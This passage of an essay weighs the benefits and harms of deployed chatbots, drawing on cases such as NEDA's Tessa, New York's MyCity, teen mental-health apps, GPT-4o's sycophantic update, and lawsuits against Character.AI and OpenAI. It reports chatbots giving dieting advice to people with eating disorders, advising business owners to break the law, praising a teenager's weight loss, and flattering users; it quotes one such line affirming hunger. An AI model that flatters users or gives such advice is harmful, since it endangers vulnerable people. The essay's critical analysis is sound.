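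The version online in 2023 wasn't the one the researchers had tested, either. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a feature in 2022 that let the chatbot generate new answers. Cass said this was part of NEDA's contract, but NEDA said nobody had told it about the change. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It suggested losing one to two pounds a week and cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day, which is ordinary diet advice but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after seeing Maxwell's screenshots.

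Another eating-disorder charity had already complained in October 2022 about Tessa's advice on "unhealthy" snacks, and Cass quickly removed that wording.

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa were separate decisions. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that she also said Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline. If the helpline would have closed anyway, users lost nothing when Tessa arrived, and it is fair to compare Tessa with having no helpline. If having Tessa made it easier to close the helpline, Tessa should be compared with the helpline. The board chair's words suggest that it did make closing easier. In either case, a deployer that closes a service can't excuse a flawed replacement by saying that users would otherwise have no service.

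Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer, wondered why the charity couldn't use both a chatbot to screen people at any hour and humans to talk to those who needed it. This is the 615 option in the invented example, and NEDA would have had to show that it couldn't afford both.

### Wrong answers where right ones are available

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners deal with the city's rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site, reported that it was telling them to break the law. The bot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in the city.

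Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the bot online, calling it a pilot and arguing that new technology has to be tried in the real world to be improved. This is partly true, and Penda also improved its tool while clinicians were using it. But Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians, tracked what happened with the other half, and had a trained person make every decision. New York offered its bot to the public, who had no easy way to spot a wrong answer.

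MyCity should have been compared with the city's published rules and the staff who answered questions about them, rather than with nothing. A shop owner who is unsure of the law may look it up or ask someone, but probably won't after getting a confident answer from an official website. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot unusable and said the city would end it to save money, putting its cost at around half a million dollars.

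Be My Eyes, a company whose app connects blind people by video with sighted volunteers, handled a similar flaw better. In 2023 it added Be My AI, which uses an OpenAI model to describe photographs. The company justified the tool by pointing to access, since blind people can use it to find out what is in front of them at any hour without asking anyone. It also acknowledged that the tool made things up, such as an item that wasn't on a menu. It told users not to rely on it for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street, and let them switch to a volunteer.

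The right comparison for Be My AI depends on the task. A blind person choosing a shirt loses little if the description is wrong. A mistake about ingredients could kill someone with a nut allergy, and the app can quickly connect them to a volunteer, so the volunteer is the better choice. But some users don't want to show a stranger a bank statement or a pregnancy test, and for them a volunteer may not be a real alternative. Be My Eyes based its warning on these differences, whereas New York relied on a general disclaimer that MyCity's answers might be wrong.

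### Mental-health apps for teenagers

Common Sense Media worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to test five mental-health apps between January and April 2026. It rated Wysa an "Unacceptable" risk. Wysa has more than 6 million users in 105 countries and accepts users from age 13. Testers posing as teenagers described vomiting, extreme exercise and other signs of an eating disorder, and Wysa praised their weight loss. A user who expressed suicidal intent could leave the app's crisis steps by choosing "You misunderstood", with no further questions.

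The rating applies only to Wysa's consumer app, not to its separate product for schools and health services. Common Sense Media also credits the company with being honest that its bot is software and with dozens of published studies. Five people tested the apps, in about 3,100 exchanges overall, and didn't measure how real teenagers fared.

Two apps that schools provide did much better. The app Alongside, rated low risk, uses a chatbot but alerts school staff when a student seems to be in danger. Sonar, rated minimal risk, has human coaches write to students while AI suggests replies. When testers simulated a crisis on either app, a person phoned the student's guardian within 15 minutes. Neither is perfect, and Alongside once labelled a disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None".

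Common Sense Media tells schools to judge such products against the standard of Sonar and Alongside, "not against doing nothing". That is sensible for a school that can choose either one. But Sonar serves about 25,000 young people in nine American states, and most of Wysa's users couldn't get it. For a teenager in a country with hardly any psychiatrists, the fair comparison is with nothing. Wysa's maker would still have to show that its app is better than nothing, and an app that praises a sick child for losing weight could easily be worse.

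The evidence of benefit for teenagers is thin. In the largest study, which tested the app Alongside, students' distress had fallen after a month, but the improvement lasted to three months only among those who were most distressed to begin with. The study found little or no effect on depression, anxiety or loneliness.

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of 11 studies of chatbots and suicide, was similarly harsh on commercial apps. In one study, researchers tested 29 commercial chatbots, and none responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. Chatbots that clinicians had designed for the purpose did better, but the evidence for this comes from very few studies, including a small pilot trial. The 11 studies date from 2021 to 2025, so they don't cover the latest models.

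"Adequate" is an absolute standard, and a bot can fall short of it and still do more good than no response. Human judgement isn't a very high standard here, since the review notes that traditional methods of predicting suicidal behaviour do only slightly better than chance. But in many countries a deployer can put a crisis-line number on the screen at almost no cost, and there the app should have to do more good than a crisis line, not just more than no help at all.

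### How far access can justify mistakes

The case for access is strongest where people have no professional for the app to replace. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Research cited by Kuta and colleagues found that only 8% of people with depression in poorer countries get minimally adequate treatment, compared with 23% in rich ones. It would be wrong to withhold a useful app from these people on the grounds that a good doctor would make fewer mistakes, because they don't have a good doctor and withholding the app won't get them one.

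The same reasoning applies to a student whose school has no physics teacher. A tutoring app that gets one explanation in 20 wrong may teach that student a lot of physics. But if the school has a teacher and uses the app as a reason not to replace her when she leaves, the app should be compared with a teacher.

Access also doesn't guarantee good care. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that in poorer countries, 60% of the deaths that health care could have prevented are among people who had already reached the health system. A health app that reaches millions but gives bad advice could add to those deaths.

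The argument fails when too many users would otherwise have found something better. Suppose an app gives its users a 60% chance of getting the right treatment. Users with no other help would have had a 40% chance, so they gain 20 percentage points. Users who would otherwise have gone to a clinic would have had a 90% chance, so they lose 30 points. If more than 40% of users would otherwise have gone to the clinic, the app does more harm than good.

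An app can divert people from care even when no clinic closes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that the dangerous answer to a worried patient is a plausible, confident one that ends the matter before anyone has ruled out something serious. Common Sense Media fears that teenagers who trust an app because it looks clinical will be slower to seek help elsewhere. This is believable, but its testers didn't measure this effect, and an app could just as well persuade a frightened person to see a doctor.

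A deployer can find out which of these is happening by asking new users what they would have done without the app, and by running a randomised trial to count how many people in each group later see a clinician. A company that claims to serve people with no other help should at least know what share of its users are in that position.

It should also plan for the app closing. Two of the five apps that Common Sense Media tested, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the assessment, without notice to their combined 3 million or more users. NEDA's callers had similarly lost the helpline and the chatbot within weeks of each other earlier.

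## Asking whether the benefit needs the flaw

An app can be better than anything else its users could get and still be worse than a version its maker could easily have built. In that case the benefit doesn't excuse the flaw, because users could have had nearly all of the benefit with much less of the harm.

To see this, we have to compare two versions of the product. Call the benefit and harm of the current design B₁ and H₁, and those of the best feasible alternative B₂ and H₂. Keeping the current design makes sense only if

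B₁ − B₂ > H₁ − H₂

In the earlier example, the company could give up 5 units of benefit to avoid 25 units of harm. The other 95 units of benefit don't affect the choice, because users keep them either way. If the repair would also raise the price or upset existing users, those drawbacks count against it.

### The tests in product-liability law

American courts have long faced this question in cases about cars and machinery. Product-liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, and a design can be defective even if the factory followed it exactly. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes two tests that California courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, usually called risk-utility elsewhere, a court weighs the design's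 benefits against its risks and considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

The second test concerns the particular design choice. A car maker sued over a badly placed fuel tank can't win by showing that cars are useful. It needs a good reason for putting the tank there.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law that many courts follow, treats a design as defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The injured person normally has to prove that such a design was available. They usually need an expert to explain why it would have worked, but they don't have to build it.

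California law can put more of the burden of proof on the manufacturer. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), falling lumber injured a man as he scrambled away from a loader that seemed about to tip over. He argued, among other things, that the loader should have had stabilising arms. The state's supreme court held that once an injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. One reason the court gave was that the manufacturer has most of the technical evidence.

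This difference could decide a chatbot case. Under the *Restatement*, a family would have to show that different training or a different filter would have made the product safer without ruining it, but the company holds the models and the test results. Under *Barker*, the family would still have to prove causation, which is hard after a suicide, but the company would then have to defend its design. *Barker* is also the better guide to judging benefit claims outside court, because a company can test two versions of its product side by side, which outsiders usually can't do.

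The law also recognises that some benefits need the flaw. The previous *Restatement*, from 1965, gave the example of the rabies vaccine, which could cause serious injury. Nobody knew how to make it safer, and rabies kills almost everyone who develops it. A company that prepared the vaccine properly and warned of the danger was therefore not liable for the injuries. An AI company that wants the same treatment should have to show that it looked for a safer design and failed to find one.

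### What courts have decided about chatbots

The leading ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Character.AI argued that its app was a service, which would have put it outside product-liability law. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) ruled in May that the app was a product where Garcia's claims arose from its defects, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

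The alleged defects included the app's failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of any way for users to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms such as stuttering. Each suggests an alternative design. Removing the stutter would presumably be very easy, while checking ages is harder.

The ruling didn't establish that the app was defective. At that stage the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, and the case settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes. No jury compared Character.AI's design with a safer one. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like this may give plaintiffs "false hope".

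The court's distinction is also easier to apply to some flaws than to others. A missing age check is clearly part of the app, but flattery consists of words, so a company could call it expression. A family could reply that it objects to the training that made flattery likely, not to any particular sentence.

A California court took a narrower view of products in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about addictive social media. It held that social media platforms are services, and that the two design tests don't suit them because everyone uses social media differently. That objection might apply even more strongly to a chatbot, which writes new text for every user. SCOCAblog answers that the underlying design is the same for everybody, even if the output varies. The jury never heard the product claims, but in March 2026 it still found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they designed their platforms.

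The main test for chatbots may come from the lawsuits against OpenAI. The Raine family's suit includes a strict product liability claim (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). In February 2026, a California court consolidated twelve cases against the company (National Law Review, 2026, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*). The cases concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*.

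In April a federal judge let a separate suit over a murder-suicide proceed alongside a similar state case, Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He was deciding whether two courts could hear the dispute and did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families did not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

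### Flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of a design mistake. It says that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its replies were too focused on pleasing users. They validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives the example of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

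The problem came from how OpenAI trained the model. During training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the added score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

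OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers said the new version felt "slightly off". But the testers didn't specifically report flattery, and OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process. The other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI trusted those users over the testers, which it later called "the wrong call".

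The update went out on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The fifth premise clearly fails for this update, because a less flattering alternative was already in use. Going back to it meant giving up some improvements, such as fresher information, but OpenAI soon decided that was worthwhile. The episode also shows how a company can mistake a flaw for a benefit. Users in the trial may have liked the new version partly because it flattered them, so their approval was poor evidence that it was good for them.

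The rollback doesn't show whether the earlier version was safe. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so his family's case concerns a version of GPT-4o from before the mistake OpenAI has described.

It's harder to say whether a company can remove all flattery and keep the warmth people value. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". Researchers at the University of Oxford found evidence for this in 2025, when they trained five language models to sound warmer. The warmer models made more factual errors and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. The study is some of the best support for the fifth premise, but it shows only that one way of adding warmth also increased flattery.

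OpenAI's later models suggest that a company can make a safer chatbot. Clinicians OpenAI recruited in 2025 found far fewer bad replies about suicide from a newer model than from GPT-4o. That doesn't prove OpenAI could have built the safer model in 2024, which is what matters in judging the original launch. But a chatbot company chooses every day which model to run, so once a safer one exists, it can no longer defend running the old one by saying that nothing safer is possible.

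### Access by minors

Character.AI tried a separate, more restricted model for teenagers in late 2024. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over time. Teenagers could still use the characters in other ways, such as making stories and videos.

According to the company, minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so it could make this change without taking anything from most of them. That undermines any claim that the product's benefit to adults depended on giving teenagers the same access. It's unclear whether the teenagers were better off. They lost the main feature, some may have moved to less careful services, and no good study has measured how much the feature had helped or harmed people their age.

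A ban on minors also achieves little if anyone can lie about their age, but checking identity documents raises the privacy objection that Kuyda mentioned in defending Replika. People tell companion bots things they would tell nobody else, and many don't want a company to hold those conversations alongside a copy of their passport. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers who breached an outside supplier might have seen identity photos from about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to prove their age. Some adults also have no suitable document.

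But a company doesn't have to collect everyone's documents. It can estimate each user's age from their behaviour and ask for proof only when the user seems to be under 18. Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and the software flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It flags 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults. The other 865,000 users don't have to show proof, though they include 10,000 minors whom the software missed.

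The 45,000 adults can prove their age or accept a restricted version. An outside service could check the document, tell the company only that the user is over 18, and delete its copy. The software would still have to analyse private conversations to estimate ages, and some teenagers will borrow a parent's ID. Even so, the privacy objection is much stronger against demanding ID from everyone than against age checks in general.

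### Crisis detection

The complaint that guardrails spoil a product for most users, which Altman made in a milder form, is easiest to test with numbers. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide in a given week. (The percentage is OpenAI's estimate, but the rest of the example is invented.) A detector flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

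The detector correctly flags 1,350 people at risk and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only about 12% of the people it flags are at risk.

99% of the users who aren't at risk notice no change that week, so this supports the complaint less than it seems to. Over a year, though, about 41% of these users would get at least one false alarm if the alarms fell at random each week. In practice, the alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as nurses and crime novelists, who would have good reason to be annoyed.

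The detector's benefits exceed its costs if

1,350 × b > 9,985 × c

where b is the average benefit to a person at risk and c is the average cost to someone wrongly flagged. This holds if b is more than about 7.4 times c. A helpline number at the end of an otherwise normal answer costs the wrongly flagged person a few seconds, so even a small chance of preventing a suicide attempt would justify it. If the company called the police each time, nearly 10,000 people a week could get a frightening and pointless visit. The complaint therefore has some force against drastic responses to every flag, but very little against mild ones.

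The company can also change the detector. The table compares the original with a stricter version that has 70% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In the third design, the bot asks each flagged user directly about suicide before doing anything else. This example assumes that 90% of flagged users who are at risk say they are thinking of suicide, and that the software misreads the answers of 5% of flagged users who are not at risk as a yes.

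| Design | At risk and found | At risk and missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 |
| Stricter detector | 1,050 | 450 | about 1,000 |
| Original detector with a follow-up question | 1,215 | 285 | about 500 |

With these numbers, the follow-up question is better than the stricter detector on every measure. It would also leave human reviewers with about 1,700 cases a week instead of more than 11,000. Real people might hide their intentions or resent the question, so a company would have to test this. The company could still show the helpline number to everyone the original detector flagged, and save stronger measures for those who confirmed they were in danger.

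Detecting danger doesn't help much if the response is poor. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes OpenAI's position that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer many of Adam Raine's questions about self-harm. If so, it often recognised the danger. According to Mondaq, his family's lawsuit alleges that it failed to disengage. The useful comparison may be with a version that stopped the conversation or brought in a person after the first few warnings. That version might have left him feeling rejected, which is a reason to test it with clinicians before release.

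### What users lose when a company changes a product

Even a good fix can hurt people who have grown attached to the old version. Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children. Soon afterward, in February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play. Many users said their companions had become cold or seemed like different people.

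De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in a 2024 working paper, *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*. They found that users who felt their companion had lost its identity tended to mourn it and think less of the new version. In further experiments, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to the companion than to their best human friend. But people who post on a forum after an upsetting change are not typical users, and we can't tell from the study how many people suffered lasting harm.

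In March 2023 Replika restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before 1 February. This was a clever compromise if the feature mainly harmed new users, who never got the chance to become attached to it, but a poor one if it also harmed existing users, who remained exposed to it.

OpenAI went through something similar in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, some of them grieving for what they saw as a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Altman admitted that it had been a mistake to withdraw models people depended on so suddenly. Huiqian Lai analysed nearly 1,500 social-media posts from the protest and found that some people relied on GPT-4o for work while others had an emotional bond with it. Many were angry that OpenAI had given them no choice.

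OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That is still many people, and the figure understates demand because most users could no longer select the model without paying. OpenAI had by then given users controls for making its newer models friendlier, in an attempt to keep the benefit without the old model.

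### Whether dependence can justify keeping a flaw

The distress in these cases was real, and a company should consider it when deciding how to fix the flaw. But it is much harder to justify leaving the flaw in place because of it. If people feel terrible when a product disappears only because the product made them dependent, then keeping it spares them a pain they wouldn't have risked without it. Doctors reduce the dose of some sedatives gradually because stopping suddenly can be dangerous, but they don't count avoiding withdrawal as one of the drug's benefits.

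Delay can also make the problem worse. Suppose 10,000 people depend on a bot and 1,000 more become dependent each month. If the company waits a year to spare the first group, 22,000 people will face the same loss. If as many people stop depending on the bot each month as start, the number stays at 10,000 and waiting only prolongs the original harm. And if dependence counted in a product's favour, a company could strengthen its case by making its users more dependent.

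But not all attachment is dependence. People grieve for good friends too, and some of GPT-4o's users may have lost something that was improving their lives. We can't tell which it was from grief alone. It would help to know how these users were doing before the change, compared with similar people who had never used the product, and how they were doing several months later. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests also checking whether people come to want the bot more while enjoying it less.

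A company can make a change less painful for users without keeping the flaw permanently. It can announce the change early, let people save their conversations, phase out the old version and offer extra support to its heaviest users. A gradual change is acceptable only if the flaw is mild enough to tolerate for a few more weeks. A bot that encourages suicide needs immediate repair, with help ready for the people who will miss the old version.

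## Weighing benefits and harms that fall on different people

After a company has measured the harm, tested the benefit and looked for a safer design, it has to weigh the remaining harm against the benefit. A hypothetical companion app shows how much of this comparison can be calculated and what moral question remains.

### Fifteen deaths averted, ten caused

A million people sign up for the app in a year. To estimate how many suicides it averts, its maker starts with the sign-ups and narrows them down by taking a share at each step. One share, 3%, comes from the survey of Replika's student users, and the others are guesses.

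| Step | Assumed share | People | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign up | – | 1,000,000 | – |
| Stay for at least a month | 20% | 200,000 | 13.3% |
| Credit the app with stopping a suicide attempt | 3% | 6,000 | 2% |
| Would really have attempted suicide | 10% | 600 | 6.7% |
| Would have found nothing else that helped | 50% | 300 | 33.3% |
| Would have died | 5% | 15 | 3.3% |

Suppose the app also tends to agree with users who say that life is hopeless, and that this known flaw causes one death for every 100,000 users, or ten in all. The app then prevents five more deaths than it causes.

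But if only 5% of those who credit the app would otherwise have attempted suicide, instead of 10%, the app averts 7.5 deaths on average and does more harm than good. The last column of the table shows how far each share could fall, with the others unchanged, before the benefit equalled the harm. Economists call this figure a switching value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, covers them alongside other tests of uncertain assumptions.

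The share of attempts that are fatal is the easiest to check, and published figures fall on both sides of the 3.3% break-even point. Conner and colleagues used American death and hospital records to calculate that 8.5% of suicidal acts are fatal, according to Medical Xpress' *Overall, 8.5 percent of suicide acts in U.S. are fatal* (2019). At that rate, the app would avert about 25 deaths. SPRC's *Suicide Attempters and Suicide Deaths* gives a figure of 3.2% for American adults who attempted suicide in a 12-month period. At that rate, the app would avert 9.6 deaths, slightly fewer than the flaw causes. Hospital records leave out untreated attempts, which makes attempts look deadlier, so the lower figure probably better fits people who tell a survey that they would have attempted suicide.

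The rate also depends on who the users are. Conner and colleagues found that 14.7% of men's suicidal acts were fatal, compared with 3.3% of women's. The rate changes over time too, and in Australia it fell from 12.0% in 1994 to 5.2% in 2007, according to *Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts*.

National statistics allow a rough check on the last three steps together. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* estimates that 14.3 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2024, and reports 48,824 suicides that year, or about one for every 290 people who considered it. If the 6,000 users who credit the app had the same risk, about 20 of them would have died without it, and if half of those would have found other help, the app averts about ten deaths. That is almost exactly what the flaw costs. (The national count of deaths includes some children, and people who credit an app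 with saving them may be at higher risk than average, so this is only a check.)

Errors in the assumptions also compound. The company can count how many people stay for a month, but the other four shares are estimates. If all four are a fifth lower than assumed, the app averts about six deaths, and if all four are a fifth higher, it averts about 31.

Counting suicides among the app's users wouldn't settle the matter either, because a net change of five deaths would be too small to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

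### Choosing the safer design

If the company could build a version that loses a tenth of the benefit and removes half of the harm, it would avert 13.5 deaths and cause 5, raising the net gain from 5 to 8.5. With the more pessimistic 5% for attempts, the new version would still save 1.75 more people than it killed, while the original would kill 2.5 more than it saved.

The company can be much more confident that it should switch designs than that its app does good overall. Switching avoids the five deaths caused by the flaw but gives up a tenth of the averted deaths, so the original design is better only if it averts more than 50 deaths. Even if the company is very unsure whether the original design averts 6 deaths or 31, it can know that it should switch.

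A company that says its product prevents more deaths than it causes should therefore publish each assumption, the evidence for it and the range of values over which the claim holds. For this app, an honest company would say that the benefit exceeds the harm only if, given the other figures, at least 6.7% of the users who credit the app would otherwise have attempted suicide, and that nobody has measured this percentage. The company should also test the claim by changing several assumptions at once, since they could all be too generous.

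### The case for adding up

To see whether a positive sum is enough, suppose that no safer design exists and the original figures are right. The app has then saved fifteen people and caused the deaths of ten others.

The argument for keeping the app is that each of these lives matters equally, so it is better to save 15 than 10. The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2015) calls this kind of reasoning aggregative. It ranks principles for action at least partly by their expected benefits and costs, summed across everyone affected. Anyone who objects that this treats people as mere numbers has to explain why five more people should die.

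Some philosophers reject adding up harms across people. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, argued that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that more people in pain means more pain, even if nobody feels the total. He thought we save the larger number of people because we give equal weight to saving each one.

The dispute is harder when the benefits are small. A company might claim that its bot gives a million people a slightly better evening and that this outweighs one death. Most people would save one person from dying rather than spare any number of others a headache, and many would reject the company's claim for the same reason.

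However, refusing to add up small benefits can leave everyone worse off. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) explains Parfit's argument about a community of just over a million people. For each person in turn, we can give that person an extra year of life or give everyone else an extra minute. A year is about half a million minutes, so always choosing the minutes gives everyone about two extra years, while always choosing the year gives everyone only one. So a company may count an hour's relief from loneliness as a benefit, provided it has good evidence of the relief and counts small harms too.

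The objection in Chappell and Meissner's title comes from John Rawls and Robert Nozick. One person may sensibly accept a painful visit to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, but when one person suffers so that another can gain, the one who suffers is not compensated. Chappell and Meissner answer that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor already accepts some tradeoffs of this kind. They add that a harm remains regrettable for the victim's sake even when a larger benefit outweighs it. By that reasoning, a company whose product does more good than harm still can't treat the ten deaths as cancelled out.

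### Justifying the app to each person

Contractualists want a justification that each person could accept. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle because of what it does to them, but they can't combine their objections. A person who faces death therefore has a stronger complaint than any one of a million people who would each lose a pleasant conversation.

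If we judge the app after the event, each of the ten people who died has a complaint as strong as anyone could have, and so does each of the 15 who would have died without it. When complaints are tied like this, some contractualists would choose the option that saves more people, which brings them close to Parfit's answer.

The app looks easier to justify if we judge it before anyone knows whom it will save or kill. If all users face the same odds, each has a 1.5 in 100,000 chance that the app saves their life and a 1 in 100,000 chance that it kills them. The company could then say that the app improved every user's chance of survival, including the users who later died.

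In reality, the odds would differ. Suppose that 100,000 of the users are under 18, and that the totals divide like this:

| Users | Deaths averted | Deaths caused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 adults | 14 | 4 | 10 saved |
| 100,000 minors | 1 | 6 | 5 killed |
| Everyone | 15 | 10 | 5 saved |

The total is still positive, but the company can't tell teenagers that the app is a good bet for them. Someone who adds up lives would also exclude minors, because that would raise the net gain from five lives to ten. The two views lead to different decisions only if the company can't keep minors out. In that case, someone who adds up lives would keep the app running for the net gain of five. A contractualist who judges in advance would probably withdraw it, because it raises each minor's risk of death by 5 in 100,000 and lowers each adult's by only about 1.1 in 100,000.

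Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates an awkward consequence of judging in advance with a vaccine that would save 999,000 children from a deadly virus but fail for 1,000 who carry a certain gene. Suppose doctors have tested the children for the gene but lost the results. The vaccine then looks like a good bet for every child, so the view Rüger criticises may allow it. The same view would forbid it if the doctors knew which children carried the gene and could give every child a safer but cruder vaccine instead. Rüger sees no reason why losing the test results should matter so much.

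Letting a company justify an app's flaw in advance would reward it for not finding out which users the flaw harms. Johann Frick, who developed the view, has a good reply to this. He says a justification in advance holds only if there are fair limits on how much we should spend to learn more. Doctors might lack the money to repeat a million tests. But a chatbot company already has its users' conversations and often an estimate of each user's age, so it would seldom have that excuse.

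What the company knows about a particular person also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Many people would let ambulances speed if that saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but they would not forbid a driver from braking for a pedestrian in plain sight, even if the delay would kill five patients. Running an app with a small statistical risk is like letting ambulances speed. If the software has flagged one user as suicidal and the bot carries on as before, that is much closer to forbidding the driver from braking.

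### Consent and the chance to avoid harm

Companies often say that users chose the product and accepted its terms. An adult who understands a risk and takes it has a weaker complaint, and it would be insulting to stop adults from ever making such choices. It is harder to say what the company must do before it can rely on their choice.

Scanlon argues that people need a good enough opportunity to avoid the harm. In one of his examples, city officials have to remove hazardous waste, and the work releases some dangerous dust. They put up barriers and warn everyone to stay indoors, but one curious resident climbs over a barrier to look, and the dust damages her lungs. The officials have not wronged her, because they did enough to let her avoid the danger.

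In an example from Scanlon, officials warn residents before removing hazardous waste, and one woman is harmed because she goes to look out of curiosity. Critics point out that the warning itself made her curious, so the choice was worth nothing to her. If the officials had removed the waste secretly, fewer people might have been hurt, but those people would have had no chance to avoid the harm. Most people still think the officials should give the warning. Contractualists explain this by saying that people in general have reason to want control over the risks they face. This is also the best argument for a company that warns adults clearly and then lets them decide.

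But a warning gives control only if the person can act on it. Users who read at sign-up that a bot sometimes agrees with hopeless thoughts can decide not to use it. Months later, if they are in despair and attached to the bot, they may find it very hard to leave, and the flaw may be affecting the judgement they need to decide whether to stop. The company can still help by letting users set limits in advance, such as naming a friend the company may contact in a crisis.

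Teenagers need more protection because their judgement is still developing. A parent's permission can help, but requiring it in the terms of use doesn't mean that any parent has given it.

### People who never used the product

A user's consent to a product's risks doesn't cover the other people it may harm. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Sam Altman. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) describes the lawsuit as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party. The estate says Soelberg was already mentally unstable when he encountered ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). Whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing is for the courts to decide, but if it did, the comfort other users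 got from it did not benefit Adams.

Philosophers discuss such cases using the example of Jeb, an imaginary Amish farmer who rejects modern technology, lives under a flight path and is hit by debris from an aeroplane. The risk can't be justified to him as a good bet, because he had nothing to gain from flying. The best reply is that Jeb does benefit from living in a society where people may pursue their own goals, even when that puts others at slight risk. This reply is persuasive for small risks that someone has taken care to reduce, but a company that ignores a cheap repair can hardly rely on it.

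Compensation could make the risk easier to justify. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm, for which full compensation would be $500,000. Paying everyone at risk 50 cents has the same expected value as paying $500,000 to each person who is hurt. Yet it would be callous to tell someone who lost an arm that the 50 cents had already compensated him. Endörfer concludes that people who are harmed should be compensated afterwards.

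Money can't compensate the dead, though it can help their families. If the invented company paid $5 million for each of the ten deaths it causes, it would owe $50 million, or $50 per sign-up, which might bankrupt it. The company could fairly object that nobody pays it for the 15 lives it saves, so making it pay for all the harm it causes could close an app that does good overall. That gives governments a reason to share the cost if they want the app to survive, but it doesn't justify leaving the bereaved families to bear it.

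### The Belmont Report as a standard

Medical researchers have faced similar questions for decades. The 1979 Belmont Report, by a US national commission, sets out principles for research on people. It says that benefits to society can occasionally justify a risk on their own if the subjects' rights are protected, but that risks and benefits to the subjects "will normally carry special weight" (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*).

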